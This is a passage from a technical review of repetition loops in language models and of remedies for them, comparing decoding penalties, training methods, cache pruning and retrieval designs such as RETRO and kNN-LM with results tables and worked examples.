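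Agents, systems in which a model carries out a task by issuing commands to other software, can also repeat actions. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested a small model that solved 42% of its tasks, and 31% of its failed actions were exact copies of an action that had already failed during the same attempt. Instructing the model not to repeat itself did not reduce these copies. They are not necessarily loops, because the agent may eventually try something else, but they waste steps in a similar way.

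### Commercial models

Duan and colleagues also tested commercial models through their providers' APIs, using the default settings. Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of the LoopBench prompts with its reasoning mode on and 6.7% with it off. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 5.3% and 7.4%. Nearly all of these loops were numerical. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 looped on about 16% of the prompts in both modes.

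None of these three models looped on the 30 AIME problems or on 200 graduate-level questions from many subjects. If the true rate were 1.3%, a model would have about a 5% chance of completing all 230 answers without a loop. The result suggests that loops are uncommon on these questions, but a service that handles millions of requests could still produce many loops.

There is less evidence about newer commercial models. Cardoso and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on their scanned pages and published transcription scores for all three, but no loop rates.

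## Trials of decoding and training remedies

Developers can already prevent most loops without retrieval by changing how the software picks each token, how they train the model, or which earlier text the model can look back on. Any benefit from retrieval should be measured in systems that use these methods, since most take little compute and chat systems already use random sampling by default.

Some methods target only repeated sequences. Others push the model towards words it has not used yet, which widens its vocabulary whether or not it was about to loop.

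| Remedy | What it discourages | Newest models in the trials below |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Always taking the top token | Open reasoning models, 2025 |
| Repetition penalty | Tokens already used | Gemma 4, 2026 |
| Presence and frequency penalties | Tokens already used | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, 2024 |
| DRY | Tokens that extend a repeated sequence | Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-120B, 2025 |
| Contrastive search | Tokens similar to earlier ones | Qwen2.5, 2024 |
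| GUARD | Tokens already used | Qwen2.5, 2024 |
| Unlikelihood training | Tokens already used | A 750-million-parameter model, 2022 |
| DITTO | Repeated sentences | A 750-million-parameter model, 2022 |
| FTPO | The token that starts a loop | Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, 2026 |
| LoopGuard | Looking back at repeated text | Qwen3-1.7B, 2025 |

None of these trials covered the leading commercial models.

### Random sampling and the limits of temperature

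Greedy decoding still produces repetitive text with models much larger than GPT-2. *GUARD* (Ding, Garces Arias and colleagues, 2025) compared decoding rules by having Qwen2.5-7B continue Wikipedia articles for up to 256 tokens.

| Decoding rule | Diversity score | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Contrastive search, k = 10 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
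| GUARD | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Human text | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 alone closes most of the gap to human text, but the text can drift away from its opening. In an example from Su and colleagues, a reviewer criticises a video game, but the nucleus-sampled continuation has him praising its puzzles. With their small GPT-2 model, nucleus sampling with a p of 0.7 or less left the text too repetitive. A p of 0.95 gave human-level diversity, but the text's perplexity was 47, about twice that of human writing.

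Adjusting the temperature also cannot correct a reasoning model that has learned the wrong probabilities, because it never changes the order in which the model ranks possible next tokens. Pipis and colleagues therefore call it a stopgap.

Their example of a model that can't tell five forward steps apart shows why. The model gives going back a probability of 0.3 and each forward step 0.14. Suppose only one step is right, and any other choice eventually returns the model to the same decision with the same probabilities.

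| Decision rule | Chance of the right step | Average visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | Never succeeds |
| Temperature 0.5 | 10% | 9.6 |
| Temperature 1 | 14% | 7.1 |
| Temperature 2 | 15% | 6.5 |
| The teacher's own choices | 70% | 1.4 |

Any temperature above zero eventually ends the loop, but even at an extremely high temperature the model has only a one-in-six chance of taking the right step. It gets out of the loop by trial and error, and its reasoning stays several times longer than the teacher's.

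### Penalties on words already used

A language model gives each possible next token a raw score called a logit. The software turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and rescaling the results to add up to one. Penalties for repetition lower the scores of tokens already in the text.

In the earlier example, "beach" had a 48% probability after "The children walked down to the". The table shows how that probability changes if "beach" has a score of 3 and has already appeared three times, while the other three candidates have not appeared.

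| Penalty | New score | Setting | New probability of "beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Score / θ if positive, score × θ if negative | θ = 1.3 | 32% |
| Presence | Score − β | β = 0.5 | 36% |
| Frequency | Score − α × number of earlier uses | α = 0.5 | 17% |

As Chen and Wang point out, the strength of the repetition penalty depends on where zero falls among a model's scores, so a setting that suits one model can be far too strong for another. Adding 9 to all four scores would leave the original probabilities unchanged, but "beach" would then have a score of 12, and the same penalty would cut its probability to 5%.

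Lazaridis and colleagues found that the harm differs between models. They asked two Gemma 4 models for a long program in the language Rust, 30 times at each setting. With a penalty of 1.30, at least 20 of the smaller E4B model's programs contained invented or invalid code. Rust programs often reuse the command "writeln!", and the penalised model began writing "writable!", which does not exist. The penalty also altered stock phrases, changing "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". At 1.15 the E4B programs showed no such damage, and the 31B model wrote clean code at every setting. The test used only one prompt, so 1.15 may still cause harm on others.

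A penalty of 1.15 also had very different effects on loops in the two larger Gemma models. Lazaridis and colleagues gave both models three prompts that tend to cause loops, with reasoning on and limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Each row covers 48 answers.

| Model and penalty | Exact loop | Repeated list entries | Endless self-correction | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, none | 17 | 0 | 17 | 14 |
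| 26B, 1.15 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 29 |
| 31B, none | 24 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, 1.15 | 4 | 9 | 17 | 18 |

The penalty doubled the number of finished answers from the 26B model. With the 31B model, it removed most exact loops, but nearly all the affected answers failed in another way. Counting only exact loops would therefore have made the 31B result look better than the 26B result.

Zhu and colleagues tried to make the repetition penalty less harmful by applying it only to tokens used within the last 100. On GPT-2 XL, greedy decoding with an ordinary repetition penalty scored 0.99 for diversity and 0.81 on MAUVE. Adding the 100-token window and a rule against stopping early kept diversity at 0.99 and raised MAUVE to 0.95, about the same as nucleus sampling. Human-written Wikipedia text has a diversity score of about 0.95, so the modified penalty probably still removed some repetition that a person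 would have kept.

A penalty mild enough to be safe may be too weak to end a loop. Under nucleus sampling at 0.9, a model cannot leave a loop once the loop's next token reaches a probability of 90%. Chen and Wang calculate that subtracting 1 from that token's score raises this threshold to only 96.1%, and subtracting 3 raises it to 99.45%. After 200 repetitions, the token's median probability was above 99.8% in ten of their eleven models.

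The frequency penalty can overcome this because it grows with every repetition, but only if the software counts repetitions over the whole text. By default, llama.cpp, a program for running open models, counts them only in the last 64 tokens. If a token occurs once in a 20-token loop, the program counts it at most four times, however long the loop lasts.

### Penalties on repeated sequences

Software can instead target the repeated sequence. The bluntest way is to forbid any n-gram of a chosen length from occurring twice. DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is more gradual. It checks whether the last few tokens have occurred in the same order before, and lowers the score of whichever token came next that time. With the default settings, a match of n tokens, where n is at least 2, gives:

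penalty = 0.8 × 1.75^(n − 2)

A match of two tokens would lower "beach" from 48% to 29%, and a match of five would lower it to about 1%.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Weidmann invented DRY, so this is not an independent test. The repetition rate below is the share of steps at which the new token extended a sequence of at least four tokens that had already appeared.

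| Method | Repetition rate | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 0.958 |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% | 0.959 |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% | 0.967 |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% | 0.969 |
| DRY | 6.5% | 0.975 |
| N-gram blocking | 4.3% | 0.986 |

The presence penalty barely changed the repetition rate. DRY nearly halved it, while random changes to the scores, made equally often, had no clear effect. DRY also did better than the repetition penalty, but this difference is less certain because their margins of error overlap. The best possible rate is above zero because some of the prompts called for refrains or exact copying.

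N-gram blocking reduced repetition the most but also harmed performance the most. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it lowered scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics by at least ten percentage points. DRY roughly halved repetition on that model with no measurable loss in performance.

Chen and Wang, however, found that DRY lowered accuracy on two mathematics tests by 2.5 to 14.2 points. Their models had at most 9 billion parameters. Correct calculations often have to restate the same expression, and DRY may disrupt them more easily in smaller models. It is still unclear whether DRY is safe for reasoning, because no one has tested smaller and larger models in the same way.

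DRY also misses some loops. To protect formatting, it ignores matches that cross a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, so a loop made of short lines may never build up a large penalty. In Chen and Wang's tests on six models, all 199 loops that DRY did not stop had at most seven tokens between such marks.

Adding a second penalty to DRY, one that grows each time the same token follows the same 24 tokens, cut the number of loops from 167 to 34 in 1,800 outputs from prompts for structured text. None of the remaining loops ran to the length limit. Without DRY's own penalty, the new penalty kept mathematical accuracy at its normal level and left one output at the limit, but lists contained fewer new items. This is the strongest result here for stopping exact loops in recent small models.

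Like loop rules that need exact matches, these methods can miss the reworded reasoning loops that Duan and colleagues describe.

### Contrastive search and GUARD

Contrastive search takes the k most probable tokens and weighs each one's probability against its similarity to the text so far:

score = (1 − α) × probability − α × highest similarity to any earlier token

The similarity comes from the model's internal vectors and has a maximum of 1. Su and colleagues used k = 8 and α = 0.6. Suppose "beach" has a probability of 0.48 and a similarity of 0.9, because the text has already mentioned a beach. "River" has a probability of 0.32 and a similarity of 0.5. "Beach" then scores −0.35 and "river" scores −0.17, so the method chooses "river".

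Contrastive search only works if the model's token vectors differ enough. In ordinary GPT-2, the similarities between tokens in a sentence are above 0.95. With similarities of 0.99 for "beach" and 0.96 for "river", the scores become −0.40 and −0.45, so "beach" again scores higher. Su and colleagues therefore trained the model to spread its vectors out, which raised the diversity score under contrastive search from 0.24 to 0.95. Human graders rated the resulting text 3.25 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 2.96 for nucleus sampling from the same model and 3.70 for human text.

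GUARD replaces similarity with a simple count. From the k most probable tokens, it picks the one with the highest value of:

probability × a^(number of earlier uses)

The method adjusts k and a at every step according to how the model's uncertainty has changed. When the uncertainty is steady, the formulas give k = 10 and a = 0.5. With these values, if "beach" has already appeared once, its score falls from 0.48 to 0.24, and the method picks "river", which scores 0.32.

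Halving a token's probability for each earlier use has the same effect as a frequency penalty of 0.69. GUARD is therefore close to greedy decoding with a strong, self-adjusting frequency penalty. Its diversity score on Qwen2.5-7B almost exactly matched that of human text, but Ding and colleagues did not test texts longer than 256 tokens. Longer texts could be worse, because ten earlier uses of "the" would divide its probability by about 1,000. Their human evaluation compared GUARD only with a variant of contrastive search. Raters preferred GUARD's coherence 58% of the time and its fluency 53% of the time.

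Because neither method uses randomness, each produces the same text every time it gets the same prompt. The methods vary the wording within a text but do not reduce sameness across answers.

### Training against repetition

The best-known training methods date from 2019 to 2022, and researchers tried them on models with under a billion parameters. Unlikelihood training, from Welleck and colleagues, adds a second term to the usual loss:

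loss = −log P(correct token) − α × sum of log(1 − P(c))

Here c stands for each token that has already appeared, except the correct next one. Suppose α is 1, the correct token is "river", and the model gives "beach", which has appeared before, a probability of 48%. The extra loss is 0.65, and it drops to 0.11 if the model lowers that probability to 10%. A second stage penalizes repeated sequences in the model's own output in the same way.

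DITTO targets self-reinforcement directly. Xu and colleagues, who measured that effect in 2022, filled training passages with copies of one sentence and taught the model to halve a token's probability with each copy:

loss = −log(1 − |Pₙ − 0.5 × Pₙ₋₁|)

Pₙ is the token's probability in copy n. If the probability was 0.8 in the previous copy, the target for the current copy is 0.4. The loss is zero if the current probability equals that target and 0.69 if it is 0.9.

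The table shows their results with greedy decoding on Wikipedia text.

| Training | Duplicate 4-grams | Repeated sentences | Perplexity on human text | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44% | 14.5% | 25.7 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, first stage | 28% | 7.4% | 27.0 | 0.57 |
| Unlikelihood, both stages | 8% | 0.05% | 26.0 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22% | 2.9% | 24.3 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1% | 0.01% | – | – |

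Unlikelihood training with both stages produced the least repetition, but the text usually had little to do with the prompt. Readers preferred DITTO's text to this text 65% of the time. DITTO, but not unlikelihood training, also reversed self-reinforcement, so the more often a sentence had appeared, the less likely the model was to repeat it.

The decoding rule mattered more than the training method. With nucleus sampling, duplicate 4-grams fell to 1.4% after ordinary training and 1.0% after DITTO, both close to the level in human text.

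Lazaridis and colleagues tested a newer method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), on 2026 models, following a procedure that the company Liquid AI designed to reduce loops. FTPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected tokens, which they took from the points where loops began. Before the training, Qwen3.5-4B looped on 181 of 400 prompts that tended to cause loops. Afterwards it looped on none, but its answers to 113 of those 181 prompts still ran to the length limit.

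The training is also easy to overdo. Without early stopping, 26 loops remained and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 88% to 15%. Gemma 4 E4B yielded about a tenth as many training pairs, and it produced 18 loops in 96 answers both before and after training.

### Removing repeated text from the model's memory

A Transformer stores internal vectors for every token in a KV cache so that its attention heads can reuse them without recomputing them. During a repetition loop, the cache fills with near-identical entries. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deletes those entries while the model is writing.

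LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for three warning signs: few distinct tokens, text that compresses unusually well, and a run of predictions with probabilities above 90%. If at least two appear and the repetition persists, it removes the repeated ending from the cache. It keeps a total of up to 1,024 tokens, made up of the first 32, a sparse sample of the older text, and part of the recent text.

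In tests with greedy decoding on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, using prompts designed to cause loops, pruning the cache when warning signs appeared cut the loop rate from between 93.5% and 100% to between 1.3% and 2.7%. Outputs shrank from about 2,500 tokens to about 1,400. The timing matters, because pruning continually, without waiting for warning signs, still left 80% of outputs looping.

LoopGuard interrupts loops but does not remove the model's tendency to form them. It intervened almost five times per output on average. The loop rates may also overstate its benefit, because two of the signs that trigger it are part of the rule that decides whether an output counts as a loop. The researchers compared it only with other ways of managing the cache, so it may do no better than sampling or a well-chosen penalty.

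LoopGuard could also conflict with retrieval, because if the prompt contains several thousand tokens of retrieved passages, a single intervention would make most of them unavailable to the model. On a test that requires combining facts from long documents, LoopGuard scored 53.6, slightly above the 50.5 scored with the full cache. But the answers in that test are short, so loops have little time to form, and the result is weak evidence about long answers that depend on their sources throughout.

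## Trials of open-ended writing with and without retrieval

The clearest evidence that retrieval reduces loops comes from RETRO, a model trained throughout with retrieved passages. In a paired trial, its texts ended in loops about a fifth less often than those of an ordinary model. Designs that mix in retrieved words or copy retrieved phrases gave inconsistent results, and much of the benefit of copying phrases also appears without retrieval.

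These trials date from 2021 to 2024. Most used models about the size of GPT-2 Small, and the largest model had 9.5 billion parameters. No trial seems to have kept the decoding rule fixed and changed only the retrieval for a model from 2025 or 2026, so these results may not carry over to current systems.

### RETRO and loops

Borgeaud and colleagues built RETRO around chunks of 64 tokens. Before training, the software uses the language model BERT to turn every chunk in a text collection into a vector. It stores each chunk with the text that followed it in the original document. When RETRO writes, three steps repeat:

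1. The model finishes a chunk, and the software finds the stored chunks with the closest vectors, called neighbours.
2. A small second network, the encoder, reads each neighbour and the 64 tokens that followed it.
3. While the model writes its next chunk, some of its layers attend to the encoder's output as well as to the text so far. This is called cross-attention.

The model therefore always has passages similar to its previous chunk available as it writes. The text that followed those passages in their source helps prediction more than the passages themselves. When Borgeaud and colleagues gave a small RETRO only the following text, it kept 56% of the improvement in prediction that retrieval brings, compared with 22% when they gave it only the similar passages.

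In *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) rebuilt RETRO and compared it with ordinary GPT models at four sizes. At each size, the two models had the same main network, training text (330 billion tokens) and number of training steps. RETRO retrieved from that training text, so retrieval added no text from outside GPT's training data.

Every model then continued the 5,000 web-page openings that Holtzman and colleagues had used for GPT-2, writing up to 200 tokens for each with nucleus sampling (p = 0.9). RETRO retrieved two neighbours every 64 tokens, so it made at most four searches per text. A text counted as a loop if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

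The table converts the published percentages into numbers of texts. The p-value, calculated here with a standard test for two proportions, is the probability of a gap at least this large if retrieval made no difference.

| Parameters, GPT and RETRO | GPT loops | RETRO loops | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126M and 148M | 143 (2.86%) | 113 (2.26%) | 21% | 0.06 |
| 357M and 410M | 85 (1.70%) | 75 (1.50%) | 12% | 0.43 |
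| 1.3B and 1.5B | 72 (1.44%) | 48 (0.96%) | 33% | 0.03 |
| 8.3B and 9.5B | 70 (1.40%) | 56 (1.12%) | 20% | 0.21 |
| All four | 370 (1.85%) | 292 (1.46%) | 21% | 0.002 |

The difference is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level for only one of the four sizes, which is weak evidence after four tests. The pooled result is much stronger evidence. RETRO looped in 78 fewer texts out of 20,000, and the 95% confidence interval for the relative reduction runs from about 8% to 32%.

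These p-values are approximate because the test treats every text as independent, but all eight models continued the same openings, and some openings, such as song lyrics, probably make any model more likely to loop. A better test would pair the two texts written from each opening, which requires the results for individual prompts. The trial also had only one trained model of each kind at each size, so chance differences in training could account for some of the gap.

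RETRO's extra parameters might also explain the reduction, since its encoder and added attention layers make it 14% to 17% larger than its GPT partner. Larger GPT models looped less often. If the rate fell smoothly between the two smallest GPT models, a GPT the size of the smallest RETRO (148 million parameters) would loop in about 132 texts instead of 143. The smallest RETRO looped in 30 fewer texts than its partner, so size would account for 11 of those 30. At the other three sizes, the same calculation accounts for at most two loops. Size therefore explains little of the overall reduction.

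Retrieval reduced looping, but developers can reduce it more in other ways. Increasing GPT from 126 million to 357 million parameters cut its loops by 41%, about twice the reduction from retrieval. Holtzman and colleagues used the same openings and the same rule for loops, and their GPT-2 Large looped in only 0.36% of texts with nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, well below every rate in the table. The models differ in more than p, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a slightly higher p could remove more loops than RETRO's database of 330 billion tokens.

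RETRO achieved the reduction without producing worse writing. Human raters scored texts from the two largest models on a scale of 1 to 5, and the averages were nearly identical. RETRO scored 3.83 for fluency and 3.73 for relevance to the opening, while GPT scored 3.82 and 3.72.

Similarity between texts hardly changed either. Self-BLEU was 0.30 for the two smaller RETRO models and 0.29 for their GPT partners, and the larger pairs had equal scores. The Zipf coefficient stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 for all models. Wang, Ping and colleagues conclude that variety depends mainly on the part of the network that generates the text, which both models share. However, their test is narrow because each model wrote only one text for each of 5,000 different openings. The scores measure how much wording is shared between texts on different subjects, so they don't show whether RETRO would give more varied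 answers to the same prompt.

### kNN-LM and TRIME mix in retrieved words

kNN-LM, the design that Khandelwal and colleagues introduced, leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts its output. The software first runs the model over a text collection. For every position it stores the model's internal vector for the preceding text, together with the word that came next. While the model writes, the software looks up the stored vectors closest to the current one and lets the words attached to them vote, with closer matches counting for more:

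P_kNN(w) ∝ sum of exp(−distance) over the retrieved contexts that w followed

It then mixes this with the model's own probabilities:

P(w) = λ × P_kNN(w) + (1 − λ) × P_LM(w)

The setting λ is the weight given to the retrieved words. In the earlier example, the model gives "beach" 48%, "river" 32%, "park" 16% and "quarry" 4%. If the retrieved contexts give "river" 70% and "quarry" 30%, a λ of 0.25 raises "river" to 41.5% and lowers "beach" to 36%, so greedy decoding now picks "river".

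kNN-LM adds retrieval after training, so the model is not trained to use it. TRIME, a later design by Zhong, Lei and Chen, mixes probabilities in the same way but trains the model with retrieval, using other text in the same training batch in place of the database.

In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) tested kNN-LM and TRIME on 5,000 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words. Each model read 100 tokens and wrote the next 150, with nucleus sampling at 0.8. For kNN-LM they used a GPT-2 Small model further trained on Wikipedia. The TRIME model was about twice as large, and its version without retrieval had no external database but could still look up its own recent text.

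| Model | Seq-rep-1 | MAUVE | Perplexity according to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.773 | 13.1 |
| GPT-2 Small with kNN-LM retrieval | 0.53 | 0.793 | 14.8 |
| TRIME without external retrieval | 0.40 | 0.889 | 23.1 |
| TRIME with external retrieval | 0.39 | 0.885 | 24.7 |

Seq-rep-1 here is evidently the share of single tokens that duplicate earlier ones, because the researchers read higher scores as more repetition, although their written definition mentions unique tokens. A 150-token text has about six more distinct tokens with kNN-LM, and one or two more with TRIME. Wang, Song and colleagues call the improvement marginal and probably insignificant. The score also counts repeats of common words such as "the" and "of", so it is a poor measure of loops.

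Three professional editors compared 45 pairs of texts and saw no overall difference in quality, choosing plain GPT-2 51% of the time and the retrieval-based kNN-LM 49%. They found 37% of the choices hard, and all three agreed on only 17 pairs, compared with about 11 expected from random choices. With so few editors, the comparison could have missed a modest difference in quality, but it rules out a large one.

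Retrieval helped both models predict human text, so the null result is surprising at first. GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia fell from 14.8 to 12.6 with kNN-LM. But Wang, Song and colleagues found that the effect was uneven. Retrieval made the correct next token more probable in 42% of cases and less probable in the other 58%. A few large gains, perhaps on names and dates that appear in the database, can lower the average perplexity, but all the small losses still affect the text when a model writes 150 tokens in a row.

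Retrieval also gets worse as the text grows. The stored vectors all come from human writing, but the query comes from the text the model has just written. As small oddities accumulate in that text, the query vector drifts away from all the stored ones, and the retrieved probabilities spread over many words. Wang, Song and colleagues compared the entropy (the spread) of the retrieved probabilities with that of the model's own. The ratio of retrieved to model entropy rose steadily with the length of the text, and the two sets of probabilities increasingly disagreed.

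### Copying whole phrases

CoG, the model from Lan and colleagues, goes further than the other designs by copying retrieved phrases directly into its text. It first finds the 1,024 documents most relevant to the opening, which contain about 950,000 candidate phrases on average, and computes a vector for each phrase that depends on the surrounding sentences. The model then computes a vector for the text so far and scores each phrase by how well the two vectors match. It scores ordinary tokens the same way, so it can still write a word that isn't in the documents. Greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring candidate, and sampling turns the scores into probabilities.

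Lan and colleagues compared CoG with GPT-2 Small, kNN-LM and a small RETRO on WikiText-103, giving each model 32 tokens and having it generate 128 more. A year later, Liu, Ji and colleagues repeated most of the comparison in *Generation with Dynamic Vocabulary* (2024) and added two models. The first, their own, takes phrases of two to eight tokens from 32 retrieved documents and adds them to the model's vocabulary as single tokens. The second uses no retrieval and permanently adds the 10,000 most frequent token pairs to the vocabulary.

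The table gives rep-2, the percentage of duplicate token pairs.

| Model | Greedy, Lan and colleagues | Greedy, Liu, Ji and colleagues | Nucleus, first study | Nucleus, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, no retrieval | 43.56 | 41.96 | 5.10 | 5.40 |
| kNN-LM | 43.79 | – | 3.33 | – |
| RETRO | 44.65 | 43.78 | 6.21 | 5.83 |
| CoG | 28.14 | 34.77 | 7.31 | 5.43 |
| Frequent pairs as tokens, no retrieval | – | 33.78 | – | 4.18 |
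| Retrieved phrases as tokens | – | 27.77 | – | 4.59 |

In the original study, CoG cut repetition under greedy decoding by more than a third. Its text was still very repetitive, since 21% of its 4-grams were duplicates, compared with 0.5% for plain GPT-2 with nucleus sampling. CoG also had 248 million parameters, twice as many as GPT-2 Small. When Liu, Ji and colleagues ran it again, its advantage over GPT-2 shrank from 15 points to 7.

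With nucleus sampling, CoG scored worse on repetition than the plain model in the original study and about the same in the repeat study. The original gap of 2.2 points is only about three extra duplicate word pairs in a 128-token text. Copying the same four-word phrase a second time would produce that gap. CoG can do this in one step, whereas a normal model would have to choose the same four words one at a time. This may be why phrase copying can add repetition under sampling, although neither study tested it.

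The model with frequent pairs as tokens is the most important comparison for judging retrieval. It achieved 58% of the reduction in greedy repetition that Liu, Ji and colleagues got from retrieved phrases, and did slightly better than their run of CoG. With nucleus sampling, it had the lowest rep-2 in the second study. So much of the gain from phrase models seems to come from writing in longer units. Fu and colleagues had found something similar when they merged high-inflow word pairs into single tokens. The comparison is a little uneven because the pair model trained for 150,000 steps and the retrieval model for 400,000.

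Training details also had a large effect on diversity. Liu, Ji and colleagues tried 16 ways of choosing the phrases and wrong answers that their model learned from. All 16 versions used retrieved phrases, but their diversity scores with greedy decoding ranged from 0.41 to 0.68. That range is as wide as the gain over plain GPT-2, which scored 0.24, compared with 0.47 for the main version of their model. Their method also raised the score of a larger model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, from 0.33 to 0.54.

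A larger collection did not increase diversity. When Lan and colleagues replaced the 100 million words of WikiText-103 with more than 3 billion words of Wikipedia, CoG's diversity score under greedy decoding fell from 0.43 to 0.40, and kNN-LM's fell from 0.22 to 0.20. If loops formed because the model ran out of things to write about, thirty times as much material should have raised these scores.

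Ordinary training on a text can also raise diversity almost as much as retrieving from it. Liu, Ji and colleagues tested models on legal documents with greedy decoding. GPT-2 had a diversity score of 0.72 before further training on legal text and 0.80 after it. CoG, which had trained only on Wikipedia but copied phrases from the legal text, scored 0.82, and the model with retrieved phrases as tokens scored 0.83.

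Phrase copying may still be useful. When Lan and colleagues asked graders to compare continuations for 100 openings, the graders preferred CoG's in 48 cases and GPT-2's in 28. They judged fluency and informativeness, which a model can improve without repeating itself less.

### A test on more varied text

*Retrieval Is Accurate Generation* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that skips CoG's document search and chooses directly from an index of 137 million Wikipedia phrases. In tests on MiniPile, a general text collection, the model read 128-token openings and continued each for another 128 tokens, sampling with p set to 0.95.

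| Model | Diversity score | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 as released | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 after training on MiniPile | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| kNN-LM | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| RETRO | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| CoG | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Direct phrase retrieval | 0.76 | 0.82 |

CoG has by far the lowest diversity score. Cao and colleagues report that it often wrote similar, meaningless sentences. It scored much higher on Wikipedia, at 0.89 with nucleus sampling. CoG's developers had designed and tuned it on Wikipedia, so the less familiar material may explain the difference. Still, the low score shows that phrase copying can produce very repetitive text even with random sampling.

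Cao and colleagues' own model wrote text that was much closer to human writing, as measured by MAUVE, but slightly more repetitive than text from either version of GPT-2. kNN-LM had the highest diversity score, but the lowest MAUVE score and the worst coherence score.

Lan and colleagues' results fit that pattern. With nucleus sampling, kNN-LM produced fewer duplicate pairs than any other model in their study. But its text had a perplexity of 78 under GPT-2 Large, compared with 37 for plain GPT-2 and 19 for human writing, so the extra variety apparently came from unlikely words. As with the Reddit posts that Ma and Rajtmajer called "word salad", the better diversity score doesn't indicate better writing.

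### Why the studies disagree

The studies conflict less than they appear to, partly because they measured different things. The RETRO trial at four sizes counted texts that end in a loop, which are rare under nucleus sampling. The two comparisons of small models used rep-2, which averages duplicate pairs over all texts. Suppose a looping text has a rep-2 of 50 and an ordinary one has a rep-2 of 5. Cutting loops from 1.85% to 1.46% of texts would then lower the average rep-2 by less than 0.2 points. The two comparisons could not have detected an effect that small, since their scores for the same plain GPT-2 under nucleus sampling differ by 0.3 points.

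The studies also used very different RETRO models. Wang, Ping and colleagues trained theirs on 330 billion tokens. Lan and colleagues had no trained RETRO available, so they trained a small one from scratch on WikiText-103. Their other models started from a trained GPT-2. Borgeaud and colleagues had already trained RETRO from scratch on WikiText-103, and it predicted Wikipedia text worse than a model without retrieval because the extra weights made it memorise the small training set. The slightly higher repetition of Lan and colleagues' RETRO is therefore poor evidence against the design.

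For kNN-LM, the decoding rule explains the split result, and the mixing formula shows how. Suppose the model is in a loop and gives the loop's next token a probability of q. If retrieval gives that token no votes at all, it still keeps (1 − λ)q after mixing. The strongest possible rival would receive every retrieved vote and all of the model's remaining probability, or λ + (1 − λ)(1 − q). Greedy decoding therefore stays in the loop whenever:

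q > 1 / (2(1 − λ))

With the λ of 0.118 that Lan and colleagues used, retrieved text cannot change what greedy decoding picks once the language model gives a token a probability above 57%. With the 0.25 that Wang, Song and colleagues used, the limit is 67%. Self-reinforcement can push the probabilities in a loop well above both limits. In the trial, kNN-LM with greedy decoding repeated itself almost exactly as much as plain GPT-2.

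Sampling is different because it can choose a token other than the most likely one. When p is 0.95 and a loop's next token has a probability of 99%, the nucleus contains only that token, so the model cannot leave the loop. If none of the retrieved words match the token and λ is 0.118, mixing lowers its probability to 87%, and the nucleus must include other tokens. The chance of leaving the loop is then at least 8% per token, or at least 57% over one cycle of a ten-token loop. This is consistent with the drop in rep-2 from 5.10 to 3.33. It also explains the drawback of retrieval, because the same mixing adds unlikely words where the text was going well.

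RETRO has no such fixed limit, because the retrieved text enters the network before it calculates any probabilities. A model that has learned to rely on that text can in principle escape a repetitive loop completely. Training with retrieval seems to be necessary for this. When Wang, Ping and colleagues placed retrieved text before the question for an ordinary GPT that had not been trained with retrieval, its accuracy on their test tasks dropped to around 24.5%.

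### How retrieval could break a loop or feed it

Borgeaud and colleagues published samples from a 7.5-billion-parameter RETRO with retrieval on and off. In one, the prompt was the opening of *Hamlet*. Without retrieval, the model invented a dialogue in which one character keeps answering "Approach me not". With retrieval, it continued with Shakespeare's text, which it copied from the database.

The second prompt was about beavers. Without retrieval, the model soon switched to frogs, kangaroos and penguins. With retrieval, it stayed on beavers and became more repetitive as a result. It used the words "use their" nine times in about three short paragraphs, describing the beavers' teeth, jaws and flat tails. The search had also returned overlapping parts of the same children's text for successive chunks. Two hand-picked samples can't show which outcome is more common, but the beaver text is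 a plausible example of a general drawback of staying on one subject, which is that the same words are more likely to recur.

The *Hamlet* sample raises the question of how much of RETRO's improvement in the larger trial came from copying. The openings in that trial came from web pages, as did part of the database, so RETRO may sometimes have found the original page, or a near copy, and continued from it. Wang, Ping and colleagues suggest that referring to retrieved human text reduced the repetition, but they did not measure how much of the output matched the retrieved passages. If most of the improvement came from copying, the benefit would be smaller for a user who asks for something new.

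An argument similar to Pakniyat's proof that greedy decoding ends in a cycle applies to RETRO, although the proof itself does not cover systems that retrieve text as they write. If the database is fixed and the search always returns the same result for the same chunk, the model's text determines what it retrieves. The number of possible states is still finite, so the output must eventually repeat. The argument would fail only if the source changed independently of the text, as a live news feed does.

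Once RETRO begins to loop, retrieval soon stops supplying new text. A 12-token loop can fill a 64-token chunk in only three ways, depending on where in the loop the chunk starts, so by the fourth chunk the query repeats an earlier one and retrieves the same neighbours. If those neighbours didn't end the loop the first time, they are less likely to do so later, when the context contains more repetition to copy.

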